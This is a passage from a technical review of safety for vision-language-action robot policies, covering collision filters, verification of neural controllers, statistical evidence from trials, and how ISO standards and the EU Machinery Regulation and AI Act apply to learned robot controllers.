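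*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) extends this design. Five ellipsoids cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and a fast image-tracking method updates the hazard's position every five control steps. Over six simulated conditions, five of them with a moving hazard, the filter cut π0.5's collision rate from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised the share of tasks finished without a collision from 29.35% to 50.43%. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

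A filter must also exempt the object that the robot is supposed to pick up, which changes during a task. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one attention component in π0.5 indicates which object the policy is heading for. Their filter uses this signal at every step and treats everything else as an obstacle. *VLPSA* uses a map of the occupied space instead of ellipsoids, and protects the whole arm and the object it is holding.

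| Filter | What it protects | Obstacles | Collisions without it | Collisions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VLSA* | Gripper | Still | 82.9% | 31.1% |
| Park and colleagues | Gripper | Moving | 76.3% | 26.9% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Gripper, wrist, forearm | Mostly moving | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| *VLPSA* | Whole arm and held object | Still | 76.9% | 8.8% |

The rows use different scenes and definitions of a collision, so they can't be used to rank the filters. *VLPSA* directly compares the paper's new filter with the older VLSA filter under the same rules. VLSA collided in 27.0% of episodes, three times as often as the new filter, but it finished more tasks (68.1% against 55.5%). The shares of tasks finished without a collision were nearly equal, at 54.4% for VLSA and 52.1% for the new filter.

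### Why collisions remained

Perception explains only part of the remaining collisions. Agarwal and Raghunathan replaced the estimated hazard with progressively better information in the condition where the hazard moved 30 cm from its starting place.

| Information about the hazard | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
| Position fixed at the start | 30.3% |
| Estimated shape, tracked motion | 22.4% |
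| Estimated shape, true motion | 20.2% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.4% |

Perfect information would therefore remove only about 4 of the 22 percentage points. The study lists several gaps that could account for the rest, but does not measure how much each contributes. The elbow and upper arm have no protection, the filter only approximates how the wrist and forearm will move, and its barrier condition leaves out the hazard's speed. Held objects may also matter, since removing their protection in *VLPSA* raised the collision rate from 8.8% to 23.3%.

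Agarwal and Raghunathan's definition of a collision also inflates the figure, because it includes any episode in which the hazard shifts by more than 1 mm, whether or not the robot touches it. If only recorded contact between the robot and the hazard counts, the collision rate falls from 53.85% without the filter to 13.17% with it.

Averages can also hide systematic errors. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a wrong name, so the filter guarded a different object, but the average collision rate didn't change.

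Some robots with a safety filter avoid the obstacle but then fail at the task. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's scenes with stationary hazards, this outcome occurred in 1.50% of episodes without a filter and 21.94% with a filter protecting the gripper, wrist and forearm. *VLSA* attributes such failures to unfamiliar states. The filter can push the arm up to heights that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy may then behave erratically.

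### Learning the limit or depending on the filter

Training the policy with the filter on would make these states familiar to it, but the policy might then depend on the filter to stay safe.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways of training a policy when a projection filter corrects its commands. With the filter *in the environment*, the learning algorithm records the policy's uncorrected command with the resulting reward, as if the correction were part of the physical world. With the filter *in the policy*, the algorithm treats the correction as the policy's last layer and computes gradients through it.

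Both have the same weakness, which the paper calls *action aliasing*. Beside the pane of glass, projection turns both (40, 20) and the far more dangerous (58, 44) into (28, 4). The two commands then produce the same motion and earn the same reward, so training does not favor the milder one.

The paper illustrates the effect with a simulated quadrotor in a fixed state, where the best action was also safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy's own actions never entered the safe set in 50 updates, so the quadrotor would have flown safely only because the filter corrected every action. With the filter in the policy, the gradient towards the safe set vanished, and the policy also missed the best action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements give identical updates for algorithms that choose actions at random and learn only the values of states.

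A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to w times the squared size of the correction. The penalty is 400w for the command (40, 20) and 2,500w for (58, 44), so training favours commands closer to the allowed ones. When the filter is part of the policy, Markgraf and colleagues add a second critic that predicts future penalties. With a common algorithm for deterministic policies, this critic improved the return on all four simulated tasks. In their illustrations, it moved the policy's actions into the interior of the safe set, whereas a penalty on each correction moved them only to the edge. Putting the filter in the policy took 3 to 12 times as much computing.

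Switching the filter off in simulation and repeating the same episodes directly tests whether a policy depends on it. Ma and colleagues measured ActSafeGuard's 100% step safety with the scaling on, so that result doesn't show whether the policy depends on the scaling. How often a filter intervenes is indirect evidence. If it never changes a command, the policy would behave the same without it, at least in the states the policy visited. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter corrected about a quarter of the commands from a policy that had never trained with it.

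A perfect filter also keeps every violation out of the training data, so a policy trained with one never encounters the harm that the limit prevents. The policy may still learn to stay away from the limit because corrections reduce its reward.

### When no allowed command exists

The cart moving at 2.2 m/s, 1.0 m from the shelf, is already in an unrecoverable state. Its barrier condition requires braking at about 3.9 m/s², but the brakes can provide only 2 m/s². No available command meets the condition, so the filter needs a separate rule for this case.

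Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the policy's original command and logs the event. The cart could then hold its speed and hit the shelf at 2.2 m/s. Park and colleagues' filter makes an emergency stop, which would lower the cart's impact speed to 0.92 m/s. Stopping is less useful for an arm in the path of a moving object. *VLPSA* points out that dodging a fast obstacle may require the arm to move faster than its speed limits allow. A safer general rule is to choose the available command that leads to the least harm, as the humanoid does when it falls away from people.

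Limits can also conflict when there is no danger. In the data of Ma and colleagues, the first joint may not turn below −1.088 radians when the robot hangs up a mug, and it may move at most 0.074 radians per step. If somebody pushes the joint to −1.20, the next command must bring it back by at least 0.112 radians, more than the speed limit allows. The sensible response is to relax the position limit for two steps, because it only describes where the demonstrators went. If the position limit protected a person on that side, the robot might instead have to exceed the demonstrated speed.

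### Physical and safety limits in the same filter

To resolve such a conflict, the filter needs information about why each limit exists. A physical limit can't be relaxed, a safety limit shouldn't be, and a range taken from demonstrations often can be. The yes-or-no checker of Ma and colleagues combines joint limits and collisions into one answer, so a "no" doesn't indicate which kind of limit the command would break.

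A single combined set is enough for choosing the next command, but it causes problems when the corrections are used as a training signal. Suppose the cart is moving at 1.0 m/s, 1.0 m from the shelf, and the policy commands 5 m/s². The filter reduces this to the 2 m/s² that the motor can deliver, which is safe at that speed, and the squared correction is 9. If the cart is instead moving at 1.9 m/s and the policy commands zero acceleration, a crash would become unavoidable, so the filter changes the command to −0.95 m/s². The squared correction is about 0.9. A penalty based on the size of the correction would be about ten times as large for the harmless command as for the one that leads to a crash. Applying the penalty only to safety corrections, measured after the filter has reduced the command to what the motor can deliver, would avoid this.

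## Proof and statistical evidence of safety

Keeping every step within joint limits, as the ActSafeGuard experiments did, doesn't show that an arm can't hurt somebody. Before anyone can prove or test a safety claim, it needs four parts. For the cart, they could be:

- *Property:* the cart never touches the shelf.
- *Operating conditions:* a flat, dry floor, one shelf, and speeds of up to 1.9 m/s at 1.0 m from it.
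- *Sensing and dynamics assumptions:* the measured distance is correct to within 1 cm, and the brakes manage 2 m/s².
- *Permitted failure rate:* none while the assumptions hold, or fewer than one contact per million hours.

Small errors in the assumptions can invalidate the claim. At 1.9 m/s and 1.0 m from the shelf, braking at 1 m/s² for one step leaves the cart able to stop with 5 mm to spare. If the sensor overstates the distance by 1 cm, the same command makes a crash unavoidable.

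Kim and colleagues distinguish formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence in robot manipulation. They warn against treating task success, greater capability or general robustness as direct evidence of safety.

### Bounding a network's output

*Neural-network verification* proves that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a range, whereas a test run checks one input at a time. The simplest verification method passes the whole range through the network, one layer at a time.

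Suppose a tiny policy controls the cart at 1.0 m from the shelf. Its only input is the speed v, and it has two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, v − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 2v − 3).

The commanded acceleration is u = 2h₁ − 2h₂ − 1.5. At any speed from 1.8 to 1.9 m/s, braking at 1 m/s² or harder keeps the cart able to stop, so the proof must show that u ≤ −1.

1. Over this range of speeds, h₁ lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and h₂ between 0.6 and 0.8.
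2. The highest u would combine the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂: 2 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9. This is above −1, so the attempt is inconclusive.
3. The verifier splits the range at 1.85 m/s. In the lower half, h₁ is at most 0.85 and h₂ at least 0.6, so u ≤ −1.0. In the upper half, h₁ is at most 0.9 and h₂ at least 0.7, so u ≤ −1.1. The property holds in both halves and therefore over the whole range.

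The first attempt failed because it combined h₁ = 0.9, which occurs only at 1.9 m/s, with h₂ = 0.6, which occurs only at 1.8 m/s. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the verifier α,β-CROWN reduces this error by bounding the output with a linear function of the input. Both neurons are active throughout this range, so the linear function, u = 2.5 − 2v, is exact, and u is at most −1.1. If a neuron could switch on or off within the range, the verifier would enclose that neuron's output between straight lines, which gives looser bounds. It would then split the range where necessary. On a graphics processor, it can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once.

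The proof covers only the stated range. At 2.0 m/s, the same network brakes at 1.5 m/s², but the cart needs the full 2 m/s² to stop in time.

Verifiers can also be wrong. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave one. Anyone who relies on a proof therefore needs evidence that the verifier is correct.

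### From one command to a whole run

A limit on individual commands doesn't show that the cart stays safe over time, because each command affects the next input. *Vancomycert* (2026) makes this point about tools that check a network in isolation. *Closed-loop reachability* includes the robot's dynamics. From a set of starting states, it computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in after one step, then repeats this for each later step. If none of these sets overlaps the failure set, the robot is safe for all the steps computed.

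Errors build up over successive steps. With the two-neuron policy, a cart that starts at 1.8 to 1.9 m/s is travelling at 1.69 to 1.77 m/s after 0.1 s. The range narrows from 0.10 to 0.08 m/s because a faster cart brakes harder. A tool that bounds the speed and the command separately loses this connection. It combines the highest speed with the weakest braking and computes a range of 1.67 to 1.79 m/s, which is 0.12 m/s wide. After many steps, the computed set may include collisions that cannot happen.

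*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a method that can preserve such connections by expressing later states in terms of the starting state and the disturbances. It also splits the sets into smaller pieces at intermediate steps. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 standard problems from a 2025 competition, in which neural networks control simulated vehicles and other machines. The required property holds in eight of the problems, and CLIPPER proved it in six of those eight. The largest of these systems have six state variables, such as positions and speeds.

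None of the six tools in the comparison could certify a quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 steps. CLIPPER did compute the reachable states of an airplane with 12 variables, but the airplane doesn't satisfy the required property. An inconclusive result means that the computed sets were too large or the tool failed, not that the system is unsafe. The proofs apply to dynamics that advance in fixed time steps, so they don't directly cover what happens between steps.

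### Checking a learned barrier certificate

A *barrier certificate* can prove that a robot will stay safe indefinitely. It is a function h of the robot's state that is negative throughout the failure set and, once nonnegative, stays nonnegative under the policy. A robot that starts with h nonnegative therefore never reaches the failure set.

The cart's barrier function from the previous section, h = d − v²/4, is a valid certificate if the policy always brakes at 2 m/s², because h then stays constant until the cart stops. If worn brakes slow the cart at only 1.5 m/s², h falls by 4.6 cm in one step at 1.9 m/s, and the proof no longer holds.

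For more complicated robots, engineers can train a network to serve as h. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the network learns to satisfy the conditions on sampled states and a verifier then checks them over the entire state space. The verifier can treat the certificate, the policy and the dynamics as one function. Engineers can add any counterexample it finds to the training data.

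An invalid certificate doesn't prove that the policy is unsafe, because a different certificate might work. Some checks can also reject a valid certificate. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) avoids such rejections with a condition that is necessary and sufficient for certificates built from neurons like those in the two-neuron example.

The 2026 competition included learned certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six certificates valid and six invalid. Researchers have verified somewhat larger systems by training or computing the controller together with its certificate. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) covers a quadrotor model with 10 state variables, but its certificate covers convergence between trajectories,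 not obstacle avoidance. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (2026) covers a quadrotor with eight state variables. Its certificate guarantees a probability of at least 97.8% that the quadrotor reaches its goal and avoids failure within 20 steps.

### Why camera images are harder

Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the property is simple. In the competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property states that one image keeps its classification when certain pixel values change by a limited amount. Some properties allow a single pixel to change, and others allow changes to all 150,528 values.

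A robot needs to satisfy properties such as "if a hand is in the way, the arm stops". Nobody knows how to write "a hand is in the way" as a range of pixel values, because a hand can appear in any position, size, colour or lighting. A range wide enough to include all those images would also include nearly every other image.

Some benchmarks define the set of images to check by what causes the images to change. One covers small camera movements, such as a rotation of 0.00025 degrees or a shift of 0.01 mm, which is the distance a cart at 1.9 m/s moves in about 5 microseconds. Another uses a generative network to produce the controller's camera images from an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway, plus two numbers for other variation. Nine tools solved all 60 of its problems. A safety proof on this benchmark covers the images that the network can generate, which may differ from those of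 a real camera.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that many verifiers handle only simple networks of shallow or moderate depth, while the latest robot policies use transformers and diffusion. The competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60% of ordinary images correctly. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties to be checked on these networks, compared with 123 for the next-best tool. Ladner and colleagues caution that this benchmark contains hardly any properties known to be false, so it may not expose a tool that wrongly reports proofs. ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks.

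### Making a policy easy to verify

Engineers can also design a policy so that the proof is simple. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) forces the policy to be *affine*, meaning linear plus a constant, in a buffer zone beside the unsafe region. An affine function on a box takes its highest and lowest values at the corners, so checking the corners is enough.

Suppose the policy controls the velocity of a gripper beside a pane of glass, and the buffer is a strip 2 cm deep and 30 cm long. At the four corners, in order around the strip, the policy moves the gripper away from the glass at 1, 2, 4 and 3 cm/s. The predicted velocity at every point in the strip is a weighted average of these four, so the gripper always moves away at 1 cm/s or faster. If the real velocity can differ from this affine prediction by up to 0.5 cm/s, the gripper still moves away at 0.5 cm/s or faster.

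The method doesn't need equations for the robot's dynamics, only an estimate of how far they deviate from affine behaviour in the buffer. If that estimate is too low, the guarantee may fail. Bouvier and colleagues also assume that the dynamics are deterministic, the unsafe region has a flat boundary, and training has converged to a policy that passes the check. The command must directly control how fast the robot approaches the boundary, so the method suits the gripper but not the cart, whose command controls only its acceleration. If commands are sent at fixed intervals, the buffer must also be too deep for the robot to cross between two commands. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a simulated arm with seven joints.

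### Failure rates from trials

When a policy is too complex to verify, engineers have to rely on trials. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the bound is approximately 3/n.

By the 3/n rule, the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 trials without a failure. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) note in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that a requirement of "five nines" (99.999% reliability) needs an infeasible amount of testing. By the same rule, it would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

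To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once per million hours, a team needs about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 125 days for a fleet of 1,000. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. If the team retrains the policy in the meantime, the earlier hours no longer directly count, because they came from a different policy.

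Trials on the same robot are often not independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, doesn't reset the scene between jobs, so one job can affect the next. It therefore advises evaluators to treat whole runs as the unit of measurement or account for the dependence between jobs. For example, 20 runs of 15 jobs without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1% per job if all 300 jobs are treated as independent trials, but 14% per run if each run is treated as one trial.

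### Rare events in simulation

Simulators make more trials possible, but a million ordinary simulated runs may contain only a few dangerous moments. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose the cart encounters an oily floor on 1 run in 10,000 and then crashes 10% of the time, for a crash rate of 1 in 100,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 10 million runs to produce 100 crashes. With an oily floor in half the runs, 2,000 runs would produce about 100 crashes. Each one counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, again 1 in 100,000.

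*Splitting* divides a rare failure into stages that are less rare. If 1% of runs bring the cart dangerously close to the shelf, 2% of those bring it closer still, and 5% of those end in contact, the probability of contact is 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000. The simulator saves the states at each stage and starts many new runs from them, so the whole sequence doesn't have to happen by chance in a single run.

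Both methods depend on the simulator. If an oily floor is ten times as common in reality as in the simulator, the estimate is about ten times too low. Importance sampling can also miss a cause of failure that nobody thought to make more common. The simulated physics may also be wrong in a way that affects the results, as it was for the navigation agents described earlier, which relied on a simulator that let them slide along walls.

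Real trials can measure the gap between simulated and real performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) addresses how to calculate a valid confidence interval for real performance from a few real trials and many simulated ones. Suppose a robot collides in 2% of 10,000 simulated scenes. The team recreates 100 of those scenes with the real robot and finds that its collision rate is 3 percentage points higher than in the matching simulations. The corrected estimate is 5%, and most of its uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs. This method helps estimate average performance, but 100 real trials are unlikely to reveal a simulator error that matters in only one run in a million.

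### Confidence intervals in robot research

Researchers increasingly report how uncertain their success rates are. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends Wilson or Clopper–Pearson intervals for rates close to 0% or 100%, where the usual approximation is unreliable. In its example, a policy that succeeded in 38 of 50 trials (76%) has a 95% lower bound of about 64%. To distinguish success rates of 60% and 70%, researchers need about 356 independent trials of each policy. The survey also cites an audit of LIBERO benchmark results that found many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

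Comparing policies that rarely fail requires many more trials. By a similar calculation, distinguishing a policy that collides once in 1,000 runs from one that collides once in 2,000 takes about 47,000 runs of each.

In a sequential test, evaluators check the results as they come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, which reduces the number of trials. According to *Physical AI*, one such test needed up to 32% fewer trials than other methods of equal reliability. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to outcomes other than success or failure. For safety, such an outcome could be the smallest distance between the robot and a person, which distinguishes a near miss from a pass at a greater distance even when no collisions occur.

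### Which evidence supports which claim

| Claim | Suitable evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| No command exceeds 2 m/s² | Verification of the network, or a filter on its output | Whether 2 m/s² is a safe limit |
| The cart never touches the shelf | Valid barrier certificate | Whether the real cart matches the model |
| The cart doesn't touch the shelf within 50 steps | Reachability proof | The same, and all later steps |
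| The cart touches the shelf in fewer than 1% of runs | 300 independent runs without contact | Other conditions and rarer failures |
| The filter misses at most 1% of hazards on average | Conformal calibration | Hazards unlike those used for calibration |
| The policy encodes the distance to the shelf | Probe with suitable controls | Whether the policy uses the distance |
| The policy uses the distance when it brakes | Steering or activation patching | Whether it brakes hard enough |

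A proof of safe behaviour doesn't show that a policy represents the constraint. For example, a cart that always brakes at 2 m/s² can satisfy a barrier certificate for avoiding a shelf without any information about the shelf.

Verification can also strengthen claims about a network's internal workings. Interpretability findings often come from individual inputs, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that some of these findings also hold for every input close to the one tested. Its tests include parts of the first two layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. A similar proof for a robot model could show that an internal signal stays stable when the image changes slightly, but not that the robot moves safely.

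### What a verified filter leaves to prove

If a verified filter checks every command, the robot's safety depends on whether the filter receives the right information, has an accurate model of the robot and has a safe backup action, not on whether the policy is correct.

Corsi and colleagues built a navigation system called FEARL on this principle. A large model processes the images and the instruction and passes a short list of numbers to a small safety network with two layers of 32 neurons each. The safety network also receives distance readings from a laser scanner and chooses the final action. Verification has to show that this action is safe for every possible list of numbers from the large model, so the large model's mistakes can't invalidate the result. Where verification fails, a filter checks each action while the robot is running.

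In simulation, with a small VLA in the role of the large model, verification covered 91.2% of the safety network's possible inputs. The filter reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 2.7% to zero, but also lowered the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. A real robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the filter, compared with collisions in 27.8% of episodes without it. By the exact form of the 3/n rule, the robot's true collision rate with the filter could be as high as 15%.

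The verification is statistical and shows with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region is unsafe. This percentage refers to the volume of possible inputs, not to how often the robot encounters them. If the robot encountered some inputs 100 times as often as it would if inputs were evenly spread, the paper's formula would guarantee only that the violation rate is below about 46%.

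The proof also covers only the scanner readings, which can miss obstacles in the room. The simulated scanner has 11 rays across 180 degrees, so neighbouring rays are about 31 cm apart at a distance of 1 m, and a chair leg could stand between them undetected. Corsi and colleagues state that the guarantee requires properly calibrated sensors, and that their system doesn't cover hazards that need visual understanding, such as a glass too close to the edge of a table. The backup action needs separate evidence of safety, because if the filter replaces a forward move with a turn, the robot's rear could swing into something behind it, where the scanner has no rays.

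Proving that the filter is safe, rather than the policy, can make testing much more practical. Suppose that once per 100 hours, a policy proposes a command that would injure somebody, and the filter misses 1 in 10,000 of these commands. If the misses are unrelated to the policy's mistakes, an injury happens once per million hours. To show that the miss rate is this low, a team needs to test the filter on about 30,000 independent hazards without a miss. It can stage many of these with dummies, which is much easier than running the robot for three million hours.

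But the calculation is wrong if the policy and the filter make the same mistakes, which is more likely if they share a camera or an encoder. The team therefore has to test the filter on the hazards that the policy misses, because the filter could have a much lower miss rate on other hazards.

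## Standards and law for learned robot controllers

Industrial robot safety has long relied on a separation like the one in FEARL, in which one system does the task and a simpler one prevents injuries whatever the first one commands.

### Hazard analysis, safety functions and reliability levels

Conventional robot safety starts with a risk assessment. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets out the steps. The manufacturer defines the machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, and estimates each risk from the severity and probability of an injury. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries to remove the hazard through design, then adds protective measures, and finally warns users about any remaining risk. For a cart, this could mean a top speed too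 low to hurt anybody, then a sensor that applies the brakes, and finally a warning sign.

A *safety function* brings the machine to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. In a typical one, which the task controller can't override, a laser scanner detects a person, a dedicated controller processes the signal, and a switch cuts power to the motors.

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades the reliability of safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures is at least one per ten million hours but less than one per million hours. A thousand robots that each run 6,000 hours a year would therefore average between 0.6 and 6 dangerous failures a year. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when needed, but it can injure someone only if a person is at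 risk before a self-test or a technician finds the fault.

To establish level d, engineers calculate the failure rate instead of running a robot for millions of hours to measure it. The calculation uses data on the parts, the amount of duplication and the share of faults that self-tests detect. Engineers also follow strict rules for developing the software.

This calculation suits relays, which fail at random. A network with fixed weights that misses a hand in a grey glove will miss it again whenever it receives the same image, so its failure rate depends on how often grey gloves appear. Duplication also helps less. Two sensors that each miss 1 person in 1,000 independently will both miss the same person once in a million cases, but two copies of the same network, given the same image, make the same mistakes and still miss 1 in 1,000.

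A high performance level doesn't guarantee that a safety function suits the hazard. For example, a scanner rated at performance level d but mounted at ankle height will miss a hand that reaches in above its beam.

### Which robots the standards cover

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. The current edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot on its own, as an incomplete machine. The second part covers integration into a workplace. Many hazards that depend on a VLA's choices, such as dropping an object, arise only at integration, when the arm is fitted with a gripper. The first part's scope excludes robots that the public can reach and doesn't mention learned controllers. The natural way to use a VLA under this standard is to let it control the task and design the safety functions to work whatever it commands.

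ISO 13482 applies outside industry. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, and the revision extends the scope to service robots. Homes have no fenced areas or trained staff, so a manufacturer can't rely on keeping people away from the robot.

Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fully covers a two-legged robot in a factory. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It is still a committee draft, so its requirements may change. A planned second part will cover integration.

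The draft applies to robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Cutting the power is the usual way to make a machine safe, but it could make such a robot fall on somebody. If a learned policy keeps the robot balanced, people depend on that policy for their safety, and a stop system that only switches it off could also cause a fall.

### Guidance on AI in safety functions

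ISO and IEC, the international body for electrical standards, published joint guidance on learned components in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional-safety standards don't yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It sets no binding requirements, but it offers a way to classify AI by its role.

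| Usage level | Role of the AI | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety-related system | A network detects people and stops the arm |
| A2 | Works within that system but makes no automatic decisions | A network diagnoses worn brakes |
| B1, B2 | Helps only during development | A tool helps to write the safety software |
| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A planner routes the arm away from people, so the scanner stops it less often |
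| D | Can't affect the safety function | A VLA moves the arm, and a fully separate system stops it |

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards cover Class I, and additional methods can close the gaps for Class II. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. Deep-learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. At level D, the class doesn't matter, and the AI may continue to learn during use. At all other levels, learning must end before deployment, and there is no accepted way to qualify a Class III component.

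It therefore matters whether a VLA with a separate stop system is at level C or level D. The report's example of level C is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act, which a VLA does if it often swings an arm towards people. A manufacturer has a better case for level D if it designs the stop system for frequent use and never relies on the VLA to keep the arm away from people.

A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn this guidance into requirements. BSI says the series is needed because gaps in the existing standards make it difficult for industry to adopt AI. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's entry for the first part, the requirements will cover AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used in development. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety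 and AI systems*, will give examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until then, manufacturers follow a directive from 2006.

The regulation has a special category for safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, explains that a third party must assess safety functions in this category. If the learned safety function is built into a larger machine, the third party has to assess only that function.

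The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that offers compliance services, argues that the term includes networks whose weights are frozen before sale, because their behaviour came from learning. The regulation also mentions a machine's "learning phase" and the intended evolution of its behaviour over its lifecycle, which supports a narrower reading that covers only systems that change after sale. On that reading, a frozen network that detects people would fall under the ordinary category for such devices, which has different assessment rules, although this wouldn't make its mistakes any easier to predict.

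The European Commission's guide to the regulation may clarify this, though it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters in November 2026, but that the drafting group had not yet agreed on the text about AI-supported safety functions.

A VLA that only carries out the task isn't in the special category, but the whole machine must still meet the general requirements. Errors in the control logic must not cause hazardous situations, and objects held by the machine must not fall. If the machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must also keep it within its "defined task and movement space".

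A position limit can keep a robot within its movement space, but can't keep it to its defined task. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, π0.5 usually did a kitchen task even when the instruction was empty, and a position limit would not have distinguished those motions from requested ones. Where relevant, a self-evolving machine must also communicate what it is going to do and why, which a VLA that outputs only motions can't do on its own. These requirements are mandatory, but if an objective can't be met with the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

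A software change after sale requires a new assessment if the manufacturer didn't plan the change and it creates or increases a risk that calls for significant new protective measures. Whoever makes the change is responsible for the assessment. A warehouse that fine-tunes its VLA on its own recordings could therefore be responsible for one, but it is less likely to need new protective measures if separate safety functions already control the hazards.

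### How the AI Act applies to machinery

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems stopped applying directly to machinery on 27 July 2026. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, concludes that manufacturers should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

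This could leave about 18 months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without the new AI requirements. The regulation's general safety requirements still apply during that time, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show compliance.

Whether the new requirements will cover a VLA depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amended AI Act, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A VLA sold to pack boxes doesn't meet the first condition, because the European Union's text says that systems intended solely for automation have no safety function. It could still meet the second if nothing else prevents its mistakes from hurting somebody.

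### A warehouse arm beside people

Suppose a VLA controls an arm at a packing station. The arm handles boxes, bottles and cups of hot coffee for a staff canteen, and people work nearby.

A scanner and a separate stop system can keep the arm from hitting someone who walks up to it. Safety engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If the system takes 0.1 s to react and the arm needs 0.3 s to stop from 1.0 m/s, the person covers 0.64 m in those 0.4 s. The arm covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. The scanner must therefore detect the person at least 0.89 m away, plus a margin for measurement error.

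This calculation depends on the arm's dynamics but not on the VLA's intended action. If a heavy box increases the stopping time to 0.5 s, the distance becomes 1.31 m. Delays also increase the distance, and Li and colleagues warn that a correct safety decision may come too late to be useful. A learned detector that takes 0.3 s longer than the scanner would add 0.78 m.

| Hazard | Conventional protection | Remaining hazard |
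|---|---|---|
| The arm hits somebody | Scanner and stop system | A person or hand outside the scanner's view |
| The arm traps a hand | Force limit | A sharp object that injures at low force |
| The arm leaves its work area | Position limit | Harmful actions inside the area |
| The gripper opens above somebody | Interlock that allows opening only over the packing table | A cup that slips out or tips over |
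| The arm puts a power bank in water | None of these | Fire |

The stop system doesn't detect that coffee is hot, that a cup has no lid or that the VLA is about to tip the cup. An arm can pour coffee over somebody's hand while its speed, position and force all stay within limits. Stopping the arm after it drops the cup is too late to help.

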